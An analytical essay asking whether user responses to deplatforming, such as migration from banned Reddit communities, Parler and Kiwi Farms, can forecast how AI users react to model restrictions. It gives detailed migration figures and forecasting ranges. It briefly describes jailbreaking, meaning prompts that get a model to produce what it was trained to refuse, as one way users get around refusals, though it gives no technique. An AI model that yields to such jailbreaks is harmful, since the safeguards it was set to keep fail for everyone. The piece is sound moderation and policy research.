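# Does the Reaction to Deplatforming Predict How AI Users Respond to Model Restrictions?

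## What community bans and AI model restrictions have in common

Deplatforming is the removal of a person, a community or a whole website by the service that hosts it. Social networks, discussion sites and the companies that keep websites online have used it against harassers, extremist movements and terrorist groups. For about a decade, researchers have followed what the removed people did next. Some moved to other sites, some returned under new accounts, some retaliated together, and others drifted away. These responses are a possible template for forecasting what people will do in a different case.

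A model restriction is any step by an AI developer that takes away something users could do, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests it used to answer, switching off an old model, or closing accounts. Developers planning a restriction, and outsiders judging one, need some idea of how users will react. The restriction protects little if most of the affected users will move to a model with fewer safeguards. But if hardly any will, a developer that holds back for fear of users leaving gives up protection needlessly.

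As of December 2026, no published study appears to test whether reactions to deplatforming predict reactions to model restrictions. The two topics have been studied separately. Research on bans mostly counts posts and accounts before and after the event, while research on AI users mostly analyzes what upset people write. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that the relevant AI research was itself split between studies of relationships with chatbots, studies of platform rules and studies of software retirement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) comes closest to connecting the two topics. It explained the protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, with ideas that other researchers had already applied to protests on social media, but it did not compare those protesters with members of banned communities.

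### Persons, communities and sites

In everyday use, deplatforming means that one person loses one account. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) gives a dictionary definition of this kind, in which a platform removes and bans a registered user. Twitter's ban on Alex Jones, an American conspiracy broadcaster, is a typical case. Such a ban takes away the speaker's audience, but audience members keep their own accounts. Some of them follow the speaker off the platform anyway. According to VORTEX's *Silencing or Strengthening?*, Twitter's 2016 ban on several far-right accounts led to a surge of users on Gab, a network with looser rules.

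*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) defines deplatforming more broadly, to cover groups as well as individuals and restrictions as well as outright exclusion. Reddit, a discussion site with more than a million user-run communities, or subreddits, has closed whole communities, including r/Incels and r/The_Donald. Their members kept their Reddit accounts, so some of the movement after a community ban happens within Reddit. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) reports that after Reddit banned the racist subreddit r/CoonTown in 2015, its former members more than doubled their posting in another subreddit.

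The companies that act against whole sites are ones most visitors never notice. Cloudflare shields websites from floods of hostile traffic. On 3 September 2022, twelve days after a Twitter campaign began, it stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. A Russian competitor dropped the forum two days later, and a third protection firm did so on 15 September. Several internet carriers then refused to pass on its traffic. The forum still came back, with roughly half its former activity. ADL (2023), the American anti-extremism organisation, examined four other attempts of this kind. In each, the infrastructure companies considered acting only after violence or heavy publicity, and the site's administrators took steps to stay online.

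Kiwi Farms could return partly because its owner held the data. Vu and colleagues point out that the administrator of an independent forum can back up everything and restore it elsewhere, whereas a social network can permanently delete a community's material. Open-weight AI models are closely comparable to independent forums in this respect, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's permission. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people hold.

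### Steps short of a ban

Platforms also have milder measures. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard interventions, such as bans and the removal of posts, from soft ones, such as warning messages, loss of advertising income and reduced visibility. Reddit's quarantine is a well-studied alternative to the ban. A visitor to a quarantined subreddit sees a warning page and has to choose to continue. The subreddit disappears from search results, recommendations and the site-wide page of popular posts, but its members can still go there and post.

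Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two subreddits from six months before they were quarantined to six months after, and compared each with 100 others. At r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, the arrival of new users fell by 79.5% and existing members' posting by 52.4%. At r/The_Donald, new arrivals fell by 58%, but existing members posted about as much as before. Misogynistic and racist language hardly changed. Because the same measure affected existing members so differently in two large, hostile communities, any prediction drawn from such cases has to give a range of outcomes. It also has to account for the severity of the restriction. According to *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), a later and tighter restriction on r/The_Donald reduced its members' activity elsewhere on Reddit much more than the quarantine had.

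A quarantine is often a better comparison for AI model restrictions than a ban. After most restrictions, the service stays open and users keep their accounts, but one particular thing becomes harder or impossible to get.

### Five kinds of model restriction

New refusals block requests that a model used to answer. In 2023, the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role-play, and users in a study that Lai cites took the change as their companion's death. A stricter written policy, by contrast, may take away very little. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, mostly clarifies rules that already applied to Claude models, although it also adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own.

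Retirement removes a whole model. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source software projects replace the models they depend on, includes the case of Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic retired with about two months' notice. Other restrictions close the service to a group of people. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a round-up of users' complaints, reports that Anthropic made Claude unavailable to minors in September 2026.

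Some restrictions leave the model in place but close one way of reaching it. Anthropic restricted outside agents such as OpenClaw, which had run automated jobs on ordinary Claude subscriptions, according to InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The closure of independent Reddit apps is a parallel case that doesn't involve extremism. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) follows users after that closure, many of whom had read the site through those apps. The case falls somewhere between forced and voluntary migration because the site's content remained available by other routes.

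Account bans shut out particular users. In February 2024, for example, OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated hacking groups. A milder step is to end the conversation, and Anthropic relies mainly on Claude doing this to enforce its rule against repeated cruelty towards its models. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy does not explicitly mention banning anyone.

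The five kinds stand at different distances from a community ban, mainly because some of them let the user stay.

| Model restriction | What the user loses | Can the user stay? | Nearest social-media case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New refusals | One kind of output | Yes | Removal of posts on a topic |
| Retirement of a model | One model and the habits built on it | Yes, with another model | Ban on one community within a platform |
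| Exclusion of a group | The whole service | Only by hiding membership of the group | Ban on many accounts at once |
| Limits on access routes | A way of working | Yes, by the official route | Closure of Reddit's independent apps |
| Account ban | The account and what it holds | Only under a new account | Ban on one person |

### Matching the responses

Each familiar response to deplatforming is paired with something AI users might do. Migrating to another platform corresponds to switching to another model, run by either a rival company or the user. In both cases, people go where they can still get what they lost. The comparison is weakest when a company retires a model, because users may switch to another of its models and remain its customers.

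Ban evasion, which is opening a new account after a ban, has two counterparts in AI use. Someone whose AI account the developer has closed can open another, as on a social network. Someone who meets a refusal can try a jailbreak, a prompt or method meant to make a model produce what it is trained or set to refuse. A new account hides who is asking, whereas a jailbreak usually disguises the request. Thousands of strangers can also copy a jailbreak prompt that works, while a new account helps only the person who opened it. Research on bans may therefore be more useful for predicting who will try to get around a restriction than how many will succeed. *The Deplatforming Debate* (Amarasingam, 2021) reviews studies in which committed supporters of the Islamic State kept making new Twitter accounts after each suspension while others dropped away, and Twitter suspended accounts faster than new ones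 appeared.

In brigading, members of one community act together to flood, downvote or harass a target elsewhere. The proposed counterpart among AI users is a campaign against the developer, with petitions, hashtags, mass cancellations and sometimes abuse of employees. This is the weakest of the matches, because a brigade often attacks other users, who had no part in the ban, whereas a campaign addresses the company that made the decision and can reverse it. Much of this campaigning is ordinary consumer protest, and a forecaster who counts it as harassment will overstate the danger.

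Many people do none of these things and instead accept the loss, use the service less, or stop using it. These responses leave few traces in public posts, so they are easy to undercount.

### Exit, voice and reactance

Two older ideas help explain why people choose one response over another. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when an organisation gets worse, the people who deal with it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice, and that loyalty affects the balance between them. The choice also depends heavily on the switching cost, which is what a user loses by changing service. Wu cites research on online stockbrokers in which that cost varied widely between firms, and an argument that customers who cannot take their data with them lose bargaining power when a service changes its terms.

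When a service is hard to leave, users who would otherwise leave should complain instead. Lai draws the same conclusion from research on social platforms, where users are more likely to protest collectively when a company makes decisions alone, offers few ways to complain and is hard to leave. Lai thinks this is why the GPT-4o protesters wrote so little about moving elsewhere. Many of them believed that a rival could not supply the model's personality because it was inseparable from OpenAI's service.

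The other idea is reactance, the urge to regain a lost or threatened freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who introduced it in 1966, held that even a well-justified restriction should provoke it. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, tested this on 57 students in Salzburg, who imagined looking for an apartment. Some read that a landlord refused them for being students and hung up. Others read that he apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused trouble, and a control group read that they got the apartment. On a five-point scale, reactance averaged 3.84 after the bare refusal, 3.78 after the explained one and 2.19 in the control group. The students' stated wish to retaliate, for instance with a bad review, followed the same pattern. Heart rates rose immediately after the bare refusal, but only after a delay when the landlord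 gave his reasons.

This evidence suggests that a restriction will annoy users even when the developer has good safety reasons for it. But the experiment had only about 19 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the students were reporting their intentions about an imaginary loss. The same article cites research in which people more readily accept decisions from authorities they regard as legitimate. For forecasting, it may matter more whether users think they can do something about the restriction. In earlier experiments that Sittenthaler and colleagues describe, a threat made people angry when they expected to be able to do something about it and depressed when they did not. Users who know of a rival model or a working jailbreak may therefore react more strongly than users who know of neither.

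Reactance is a reason to expect people to act after either a community ban or a model restriction, but it is not enough to predict what they will do. They can resist the change openly, look for a workaround or mobilise others, and their choice should depend on the effort and risk each option involves. If reactions to deplatforming predict reactions to model restrictions at all, it is probably because the motive is similar in both settings, and the prediction will fail where the effort and risk differ.

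### Differences that could break the comparison

A community ban removes a meeting place, while a model restriction removes a tool or an output. Members of a banned community have to find a new site and each other, so someone has to announce where everybody is going. The operators of Kiwi Farms used a Telegram channel for this during the outages. A person who wants a refused answer needs only one model that will give it. If this difference matters, AI users should scatter across several services and be able to move without leaders or announcements. The difference should matter less where people make AI outputs to share with a group, because they also have a meeting place to lose.

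Members of a banned community have to leave it, but users of a restricted AI model can usually stay. Cerulli and colleagues' dataset, which covers 25 interventions on Reddit and some 339,000 users, divides people's activity into four parts: inside and outside the moderated space, before and after the intervention. After a community ban, there can be no activity inside the space. After most model restrictions there is, and it may be the largest of the four parts. The same percentage therefore means different things in the two settings. If 30% of a banned community turns up on a particular site, those people had to leave and chose that site. If 30% of a chatbot's users leave after a new refusal, they have given up a service they could have kept using. A forecaster who applies the first figure to the second case will probably predict too much switching. Partial switching is also likely, with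 people keeping their usual service for most work and going elsewhere for the refused task.

People also lose different things when they leave. Those who leave a social platform mainly lose an audience, and the size of their audience on a new site depends on what other people do. *Reddit Rehab* cites a study of academics who tried to move from Twitter to Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but went back because they lacked a suitable alternative. An AI user loses saved history, tested prompts and habits, none of which depends on whether anyone else moves. That could make leaving easier, but it could also make it harder, since habits built around one model may not work with another. Wu argues that the existence of other models does not by itself give such users a real alternative. Beliefs about what can be moved also seem to matter. According to a study that Lai discusses, when the companion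 app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while those who thought of it as bound to the app grieved as if for a death. Whether leaving is harder for AI users than for social platform users is an open question, and the answer may well differ between people who use a model for work and people who use it for company.

Members of a subreddit or an extremist network have shared names, moderators and a history of doing things together, and Amarasingam stresses how much extremists benefit socially and psychologically from the connection. Most AI users don't know one another and talk to the chatbot in separate private conversations, so organised retaliation should be rarer among them and slower to start. This may not always hold, because strangers in the GPT-4o protests found each other within hours through a hashtag on X. A public network can serve the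 same purpose as an existing community when enough people lose the same thing on the same day.

### When a template is useful

A useful template correctly predicts the direction, size and timing of the response. It should also be more accurate than a simple baseline that anyone could use without the comparison, such as assuming that the usual number of users will leave this month. Suppose that 3% of a service's users leave in an ordinary month and 4% leave in the month after a restriction. A forecaster who borrowed a figure of 20% from a community ban would correctly predict a rise in departures but overestimate the total by 16 percentage points. Someone who expected an ordinary month would be wrong by one point and would have given the developer better advice.

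The measured size of a reaction depends on which users are counted. Cerulli and colleagues include only users who had posted at least ten messages in the moderated space during the previous three months, which is a sensible way to identify the people an intervention affected. A developer's figures may cover every customer, including the many who never made the kind of request that the model now refuses. A rate measured among active members will be far too high for that larger group, even if the people affected behave the same way.

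The comparison also depends on counting what users do, not what they say they will do. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examines posts on Voat, an alternative to Reddit, around several bans and quarantines, and warns against treating discussion about migration as evidence of migration. Activity on the receiving site can rise sharply while talk of moving becomes a smaller share of the conversation. The AI evidence has the same weakness. The AI Downside reported that after Anthropic excluded minors, several users said they would cancel rather than show identification, but a handful of complaints on a discussion site cannot show how many users canceled.

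The best figures on when AI users switch models come from software projects. *When the Model Retires* found that between 86% and 98% of the moves away from three Claude models, retired at 60 to 76 days' notice, came only after the shutdown. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a programming interface, the share was 13%. Across the sample, the odds of a late move fell by roughly three quarters each time the notice period grew by a factor of about 2.7. Part of the gap between the Claude and OpenAI figures may exist because replacing the Assistants API meant rewriting code, and a bigger job encourages people to plan. Even so, a forecast that ignores the notice period is likely to place most of the switching in the wrong month, and studies of sudden bans offer little help in predicting that timing.

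*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested whether experts predict decisions in conflicts more accurately when they work systematically from similar past cases. Across eight conflicts, 32% of unaided forecasts were right, little better than chance, compared with 46% of forecasts based on analogies. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. These percentages don't apply to estimating what share of users will leave, which is a different task from choosing among a few possible decisions. Having several analogies probably still helps, which is a reason to use community bans alongside the closure of Reddit's apps and the ordinary retirement of software.

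## Estimating how many members of a banned community move

Some of the most detailed figures on migration come from two communities that left Reddit for websites of their own. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) follows r/The_Donald, whose members supported Donald Trump, to thedonald.win, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates, to incels.co. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. It acted against r/The_Donald in stages, and the researchers date the move from 26 February 2020, when Reddit stopped most members from posting there. They collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after the ban on r/Incels and the posting restriction on r/The_Donald.

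### Measuring the fall in activity

Comparing an average day before the ban with an average day after it would mislead, because r/Incels was growing quickly when Reddit closed it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a sudden break in a trend. They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the measure and another to those after it, and took the gap between the lines on the day of the measure as its effect. As an equation:

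y = α₀ + β₀t + αi + βit

Here y is the day's figure, such as the number of posts, and t is the number of days before or after the measure. The indicator i is 0 before the measure and 1 after it. α₀ is the level the community had reached by the day of the measure, β₀ is its daily growth until then, α is the sudden change in level, and β is the change in daily growth. The researchers left out the 15 days before and after the measure because people registering under new names caused a brief spike in apparent newcomers.

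Daily posts fell by about 14,400 in the Donald community, or 55% of the earlier average, and by about 2,650 among the Incels, or 73%. The Donald community's daily active users fell by about 4,800, or 65%. The Incels' daily users fell by 777, which works out to 116%, and the fall in their daily newcomers works out to 150%.

The percentages exceed 100 because the researchers divided each fall by the average for the whole period before the ban. r/Incels averaged roughly 670 active users a day over those months, but it was gaining about four a day, and the fitted line reaches 960 by the day of the ban. The loss of 777 users is 116% of the average but 81% of the level on the day of the ban. Activity at r/The_Donald had been steady, so the choice of baseline makes little difference there. Its daily users fell by 65% of the average and 63% of the level on the day. Measured against that level, posts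 fell by nearly the same share in both communities, at 54% and 55%. A forecaster should use the level on the day of the ban because it is the size of the community when the platform acts.

Even the corrected figure of 81% is not the share of members who failed to move, because daily counts on the new site include newcomers and miss people who post only now and then. Counting accounts over the whole period gives a rough upper limit on the share who moved. In the 120 days before the restriction, 80,002 accounts posted on r/The_Donald, and 38,510 posted on thedonald.win in the 120 days after. If every account on thedonald.win had belonged to one of those earlier posters, 48% would have moved. The same calculation for the Incels, with 18,088 accounts before and 2,270 after, gives at most 13%.

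Matching usernames across sites gives a lower limit, because it misses anyone who picked a new name. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treated an identical name on both sites as the same person and found 8,651 matches for The_Donald and 286 for the Incels, or about 11% and 2% of recent posters. The matches for The_Donald are probably more complete, because thedonald.win let people reserve their Reddit names. The true shares lie within these wide limits, which cover only one destination for each community. After the Incels ban, for example, an older subreddit, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too.

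### Why posts per person rose

Total posting fell, but daily posts per active user rose by 31% in the Donald community and by 123% in the Incels community. These increases do not by themselves show that the bans made the people who moved post more.

The matched users' earlier activity suggests another explanation, because they had already posted unusually often on Reddit. Over 120 days, they averaged 127 posts in r/The_Donald, compared with 37 for all members, and 320 in r/Incels, compared with 20. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 43% less on thedonald.win and 31% less on incels.co, although the drop on incels.co could be anywhere from 7% to 49% because only 286 users were matched there.

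The average rose because quieter members dropped out. Suppose that 90 members of a forum post once a day and ten members post ten times, for an average of 1.9 posts. If only the ten busiest move, and each cuts back to six posts a day, the average on the new site is six, even though everyone there posts less than before. This is self-selection, because the people who move already differed from the rest before the ban. It also makes the share of posts that moves a poor estimate of the share of members who move. In this example, the new site gets 32% as many posts as the old forum but has only 10% of its members.

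On thedonald.win, the busiest quarter of matched users posted about 25% as much as they had before, while the least active quarter posted roughly twice as much. Some of this change would probably have happened without the ban, since people selected for an unusually busy or quiet few months tend to return towards their normal level.

Posts on thedonald.win about the people its members fixated on, such as Democrats, became more toxic after the move, and the matched users' posts did too. The researchers found no significant change in toxicity among the Incels.

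### Preparing a destination

Members of r/The_Donald were considering other platforms as early as 2017. After Reddit quarantined the subreddit in June 2019, its moderators built thedonald.win as a backup and advertised it in pinned posts. When Reddit restricted posting eight months later, members already knew where to go. Reddit also left the restricted subreddit online until June 2020, whereas an outright ban makes a community's pages inaccessible immediately.

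r/Incels had only two weeks between its quarantine and its ban. One of its core members had already discussed leaving Reddit with the moderators, but by his own account he created incels.co when the ban came. Members then organised the move on Discord, a chat service. The shorter preparation fits the much lower ceiling on migration among the Incels, 13% against 48%. But the communities also differed in size and subject, and two cases can't show how much the extra months were worth.

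Rival platforms can help prepare for a move. Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) report in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* that several large platforms banned thousands of accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that Gab, BitChute and Parler welcomed the banned users. Buntain and colleagues conclude that deplatforming can encourage people to seek out such alternatives, which are often more extreme.

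### The 2020 mass ban

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose their two communities partly because leaders had backed a move to a public website. Their figures therefore describe organised migrations, and a forecaster who treats them as typical will overestimate how many members move.

In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) instead chose the 15 most popular of the nearly 2,000 subreddits that Reddit closed in June 2020. They followed 16,540 core users, who had commented in at least one of these subreddits in every month from December 2019 to March 2020 and had also used other parts of Reddit. Over the seven months after the ban, 2,577 of them (15.6%) posted no comments anywhere on Reddit. Another 288 core users had commented only in the closed subreddits, so they stopped commenting too. Including them raises the share to 17%.

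This average depends heavily on r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum that had more than half of the users and lost only 10% of them. r/The_Donald lost 24% and r/GenderCritical 32%. The other communities lost between 10% and 32%, except for one subreddit with just 59 core users. The r/The_Donald figure is probably too low, because members who left Reddit as soon as it restricted the subreddit in February did not comment in March and so did not count as core users. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), a follow-up on the same ban, cites research in which reactions also varied within a single subreddit and the most active users sharply reduced their activity.

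Silence on Reddit is weaker evidence of migration than a matching username on another site. Some of the 2,577 users who stopped commenting may have joined another site, but others may have opened a new Reddit account, kept reading without commenting or lost interest in forums. Some would have stopped in any seven-month period even without a ban, and the study has no comparison group to show how many. The 15.6% is best read as an upper limit on the share of core users the ban drove off Reddit.

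### A hate forum and a conspiracy forum

In 2015 Reddit banned several subreddits, including r/CoonTown and r/FatPeopleHate, whose members ridiculed overweight people. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied those two bans before their research on quarantines. According to Cima and colleagues' summary, many members left Reddit, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. The study covered only activity on Reddit, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how many of the leavers started again elsewhere.

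Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) estimated how many members move in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. They compared r/FatPeopleHate with r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum that Reddit banned in September 2018. Both communities chose Voat, a Reddit imitation with almost no moderation, as their main refuge. They counted everyone who had posted in each subreddit during the six months before its ban: 70,739 people at r/FatPeopleHate and 24,569 at r/GreatAwakening. They then checked which of them posted anywhere on Reddit in the six months after the ban.

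Voat did not record where its new users came from, so Monti and colleagues counted the new users in the matching Voat community over six months, subtracted the number expected from the earlier trend, and assumed the excess came from Reddit. This gave about 13,300 arrivals from r/FatPeopleHate and 12,000 from r/GreatAwakening. To find out how many of the arrivals also stayed on Reddit, they looked at people with the same username on both sites. Their counts imply the following split.

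| What members did after the ban | r/FatPeopleHate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 29% |
| Used both sites | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

Members of the conspiracy forum were five times as likely as members of r/FatPeopleHate to leave Reddit for Voat, but most people from either community who appeared on Voat kept using Reddit. Counting every arrival on a new platform as a departure from the old one will overstate departures several times over in a case like r/FatPeopleHate.

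The estimates for Voat are probably somewhat high. r/GreatAwakening had over 71,000 subscribers, most of whom had not posted recently, and any silent reader who started posting on Voat counts as a migrating member. News coverage of the ban may also have attracted people who had never used the subreddit. These errors would have to be very large to account for the difference between the communities. The difference also remained when the researchers changed the six-month limit or counted only members with more posts.

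Monti and colleagues attribute the difference to the QAnon followers' shared cause. These followers had a common story to interpret and defend, while members of r/FatPeopleHate may have seen the forum as casual entertainment. The behavior of people who stayed on Reddit supports this explanation. After the ban, 70% of the QAnon group used r/The_Donald and 38% used r/conspiracy, but only 6% of the r/FatPeopleHate group used a subreddit on a similar topic.

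The researchers also measured whether relationships carried over to Voat. They linked any two people who had commented on the same post and checked how many of those links reappeared there. For r/GreatAwakening, 16.7% did, far more than when the researchers shuffled people's comments at random. For r/FatPeopleHate, 9.4% did, which chance could explain. However, the comparison includes only one community of each type, and the bans were three years apart. By 2018 Voat had been known as a refuge for years, which could have made moving easier whatever a community's subject.

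### Removing a whole site

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 112,705 Americans who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing in return for payment. These records show visits as well as posts, and they cover ten other fringe sites, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram.

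Activity on fringe sites was rising anyway after the Capitol attack, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the event did not directly affect. The affected group had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The comparison group had spent that long on other fringe sites, but not on Parler. After matching people on personal characteristics and earlier activity, the researchers had 996 people, 344 of them Parler users.

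The shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe site on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. The chance of visiting Parler fell by 7.4 and 17.6 points, respectively. Total activity across all fringe sites did not change significantly, so other sites seem to have replaced most or all of the lost activity. A rise of 15.9 points does not mean that 15.9% of Parler's users moved, because a few people visiting daily and many visiting occasionally can produce the same figure.

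This is far more replacement than r/The_Donald or r/Incels showed, and the measurement method may explain part of the gap. A study that counts posts on one new site misses people who read without posting and people who scatter across several sites. Parler's users were also unusual because they had already chosen a fringe network, and many had accounts on similar ones or habitually used them. The shutdown also came at a time of exceptional political excitement.

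Kiwi Farms members behaved differently when their forum went offline in 2022. Vu and colleagues found no significant increase in activity at Lolcow Farm, its largest rival. Discussion moved to Telegram channels linked to the forum, and on some days the forum and Telegram together carried more messages than the forum had before the disruption. Most people went back when the forum returned, and the Telegram channels gradually emptied. The members seem to have treated Telegram as a temporary substitute, which made sense while a determined operator kept telling them that the forum would be back.

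In the study, 49% of core members (the most active 9%, who had written about 80% of all posts) remained active afterwards, compared with 13% of casual members. This difference fits the self-selection among people who left Reddit, but the percentages are unreliable for forecasting because they include everyone who had posted since 2013, many of whom must have left long before the disruption. The forum's daily activity fell by about half, which is a better guide to the disruption's effect.

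### Followers who keep their accounts

When a platform bans a prominent person, that person's audience can stay. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* examined 165 removals of 101 influencers between 2016 and 2021. It compared influencers whom platforms had just removed with those removed later, and measured public attention by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. Twelve months after a removal, searches were 63% lower and page views 43% lower than they would otherwise have been. Temporary bans reduced attention about as much as permanent ones. The reduction was larger for people who were already famous and for people removed for spreading misinformation.

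These results seem to contradict the Parler study, which two of the same researchers worked on. The researchers suggest that some attention is deliberate and some coincidental. Many Twitter users came across Alex Jones without looking for him, and they did not seek him out elsewhere after he was banned. People on Parler had gone there on purpose. If this is right, a ban mostly removes casual attention, and the committed audience looks for a replacement. But searches are an imperfect test of this idea, because a devoted follower who has bookmarked an influencer's new page has no reason to search for the name.

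A survey of Twitter users gives more direct evidence about bystanders. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) uses posts from 1,778 accounts whose owners answered questions about their politics around the 2020 election. In January 2021, Twitter suspended Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. By April 2022, 1,335 of the surveyed accounts (75%) were still active. Only conservative-leaning people were significantly less likely to remain, and Buntain and Snegovaya found no general flight from Twitter. The other 25% can't be used to estimate how many people left in protest, since some would have abandoned their accounts over those 15 months anyway.

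People seem to move more completely when they lose their own accounts. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied verified users of Gettr, a conservative alternative to Twitter. It compared those Twitter had banned with similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The two groups differed only in how active they were on Gettr and how long they stayed, and Vu and colleagues cite this research as showing that the banned users were more active. This suggests that AI users will move more completely after account bans than after new refusals, which leave their accounts open.

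### Which members move

*Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) tested which traits predicted moving from r/The_Donald to thedonald.win and from r/FatPeopleHate to Voat. It included only people with at least ten posts in the subreddit before the ban, and counted them as having moved once they had posted five times on the new site under the same username. Its figures imply that about 23% of r/The_Donald's active members, defined this way, moved, as did 11% of r/FatPeopleHate's.

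They treated the decision as two steps, first whether to post on the new site and then, for those who did, whether to keep posting on Reddit as well. They used a statistical correction because the people facing the second decision were not a random sample of the community.

In both communities, members were more likely to move if their earlier posts were more toxic or more emotional. They were also more likely to move if they used few other subreddits, or mostly ones similar to the banned one. At r/The_Donald, a 30% drop in the variety of a member's interests raised the estimated probability of moving by 18%, while a 20% rise in toxicity raised it by 8%. Angry or anxious wording made no significant difference. Cima and colleagues also found a link with toxicity in the 2020 mass ban. In 14 of the 15 subreddits, the people who fell silent had been more toxic than those who stayed.

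According to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, Newell and others studied the 2015 bans and found that sites such as Voat struggled to match Reddit's range of communities. This variety probably matters because a person with many interests has more to lose by leaving a large platform.

Members who had exchanged replies with people already on the new site were no more likely to move there. Among those who moved, members with such ties were more likely to use both sites. Some members may still have followed friends, because the researchers could not see conversations on Discord or in private messages.

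The number of earlier posts did not significantly predict moving either, although there is evidence that people who moved had been much more active than average. The minimum of ten posts probably explains this discrepancy. Once a study excludes the large group of casual members, the remaining differences in activity are less useful for forecasting than what people post and where else they spend time.

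Russo and colleagues also built a program to predict each person's decisions from their behaviour before the ban. It scored 0.84 for the first step and 0.88 for the second, where 1 is perfect. They left out many people who had not moved when training it, to make the numbers of movers and stayers more similar. It may therefore do less well in a real community, where most people stay. It also needs each person's posting history, which platforms have but outside forecasters often lack.

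### Ranges for a forecast

The cases suggest different starting estimates depending on how well a community has prepared and how much its members care about what they share. The figures below are proportions of members who had posted recently, not of all subscribers or readers.

| Situation | Leave the old platform | Post at the main new site | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual shared interest, with a known refuge | About 20% | 10–20% | r/FatPeopleHate |
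| Strong shared identity, with leaders but little time to prepare | No estimate | 2–13% | r/Incels |
| Shared cause, with a destination that members already know | 25–40% | 10–50% | r/The_Donald, r/GreatAwakening |

The columns overlap because many people use both sites. The share who move completely is smaller than either column suggests, at 4% for r/FatPeopleHate and 20% for r/GreatAwakening.

In a community with no active leaders, agreed destination or strong cause, the share of members who move to any single site should be lower than in all three rows of the table. Few researchers have studied such communities, because there is little to measure when members don't move. The best available guide is the mass ban of 2020, which suggests that 10–15% of regular members will stop posting on the old platform, including those who would have stopped anyway.

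Nobody has tested the three conditions separately. r/The_Donald had committed leaders, a tested backup site and a political cause, so we can't tell from its record which mattered most. A prepared destination is the easiest to check in advance, because moderators have to advertise it to members. Committed leaders are harder to identify, because some act only after the ban, as the founder of incels.co did.

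The removal of a whole site needs a separate forecast. If people already use similar sites that are still open, as with Parler, most of the activity may continue elsewhere. If the operator can restore the site, as at Kiwi Farms, the better forecast is a temporary move followed by a return at about half the former level.

If a subreddit had 10,000 recent posters, a shared cause and a well-advertised backup site, these figures imply that between 1,000 and 5,000 people would move to the new site. If the same subreddit had no backup site and no one trying to organise a move, a more reasonable forecast would be a few hundred people at any one destination, and perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 of its regular members would stop posting on Reddit.

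## Judging how people change after they move

A common objection to deplatforming is that it leaves a smaller but more extreme group. Vu and colleagues largely agree, and write that bans have often made hateful groups and individuals more radical. They cite eight examples, but only two, the moves to Gab and to thedonald.win, concern what people wrote. The other six concern how fast a new forum grew, how active people were, whether a community survived or which site it chose, and a community can survive and stay active without becoming more extreme.

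Researchers usually measure extremity by toxicity. Programs such as Google's Perspective score each post from 0 to 1, according to how likely a human moderator would be to flag it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Researchers can compare millions of posts this way, but the scores capture tone better than belief, so a calm argument for violence may score low and a friendly insult may score high.

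### Why a new site can look more extreme

Self-selection can make a new site more toxic than the old one, just as it can raise the number of posts per person, even if nobody has changed. Suppose ten of a forum's 100 members write toxic posts 30% of the time and the other 90 do so 5% of the time. If everyone posts equally often, 7.5% of the forum's posts are toxic. If only the ten move, 30% of the posts on the new site are toxic.

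Laxer rules are another possible explanation. People may write things that the old site's moderators would have removed, and researchers can then see those posts. Members may also pick up the language and opinions of the people around them. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Before the ban | First posts on the new site | Months later |
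|---|---|---|---|
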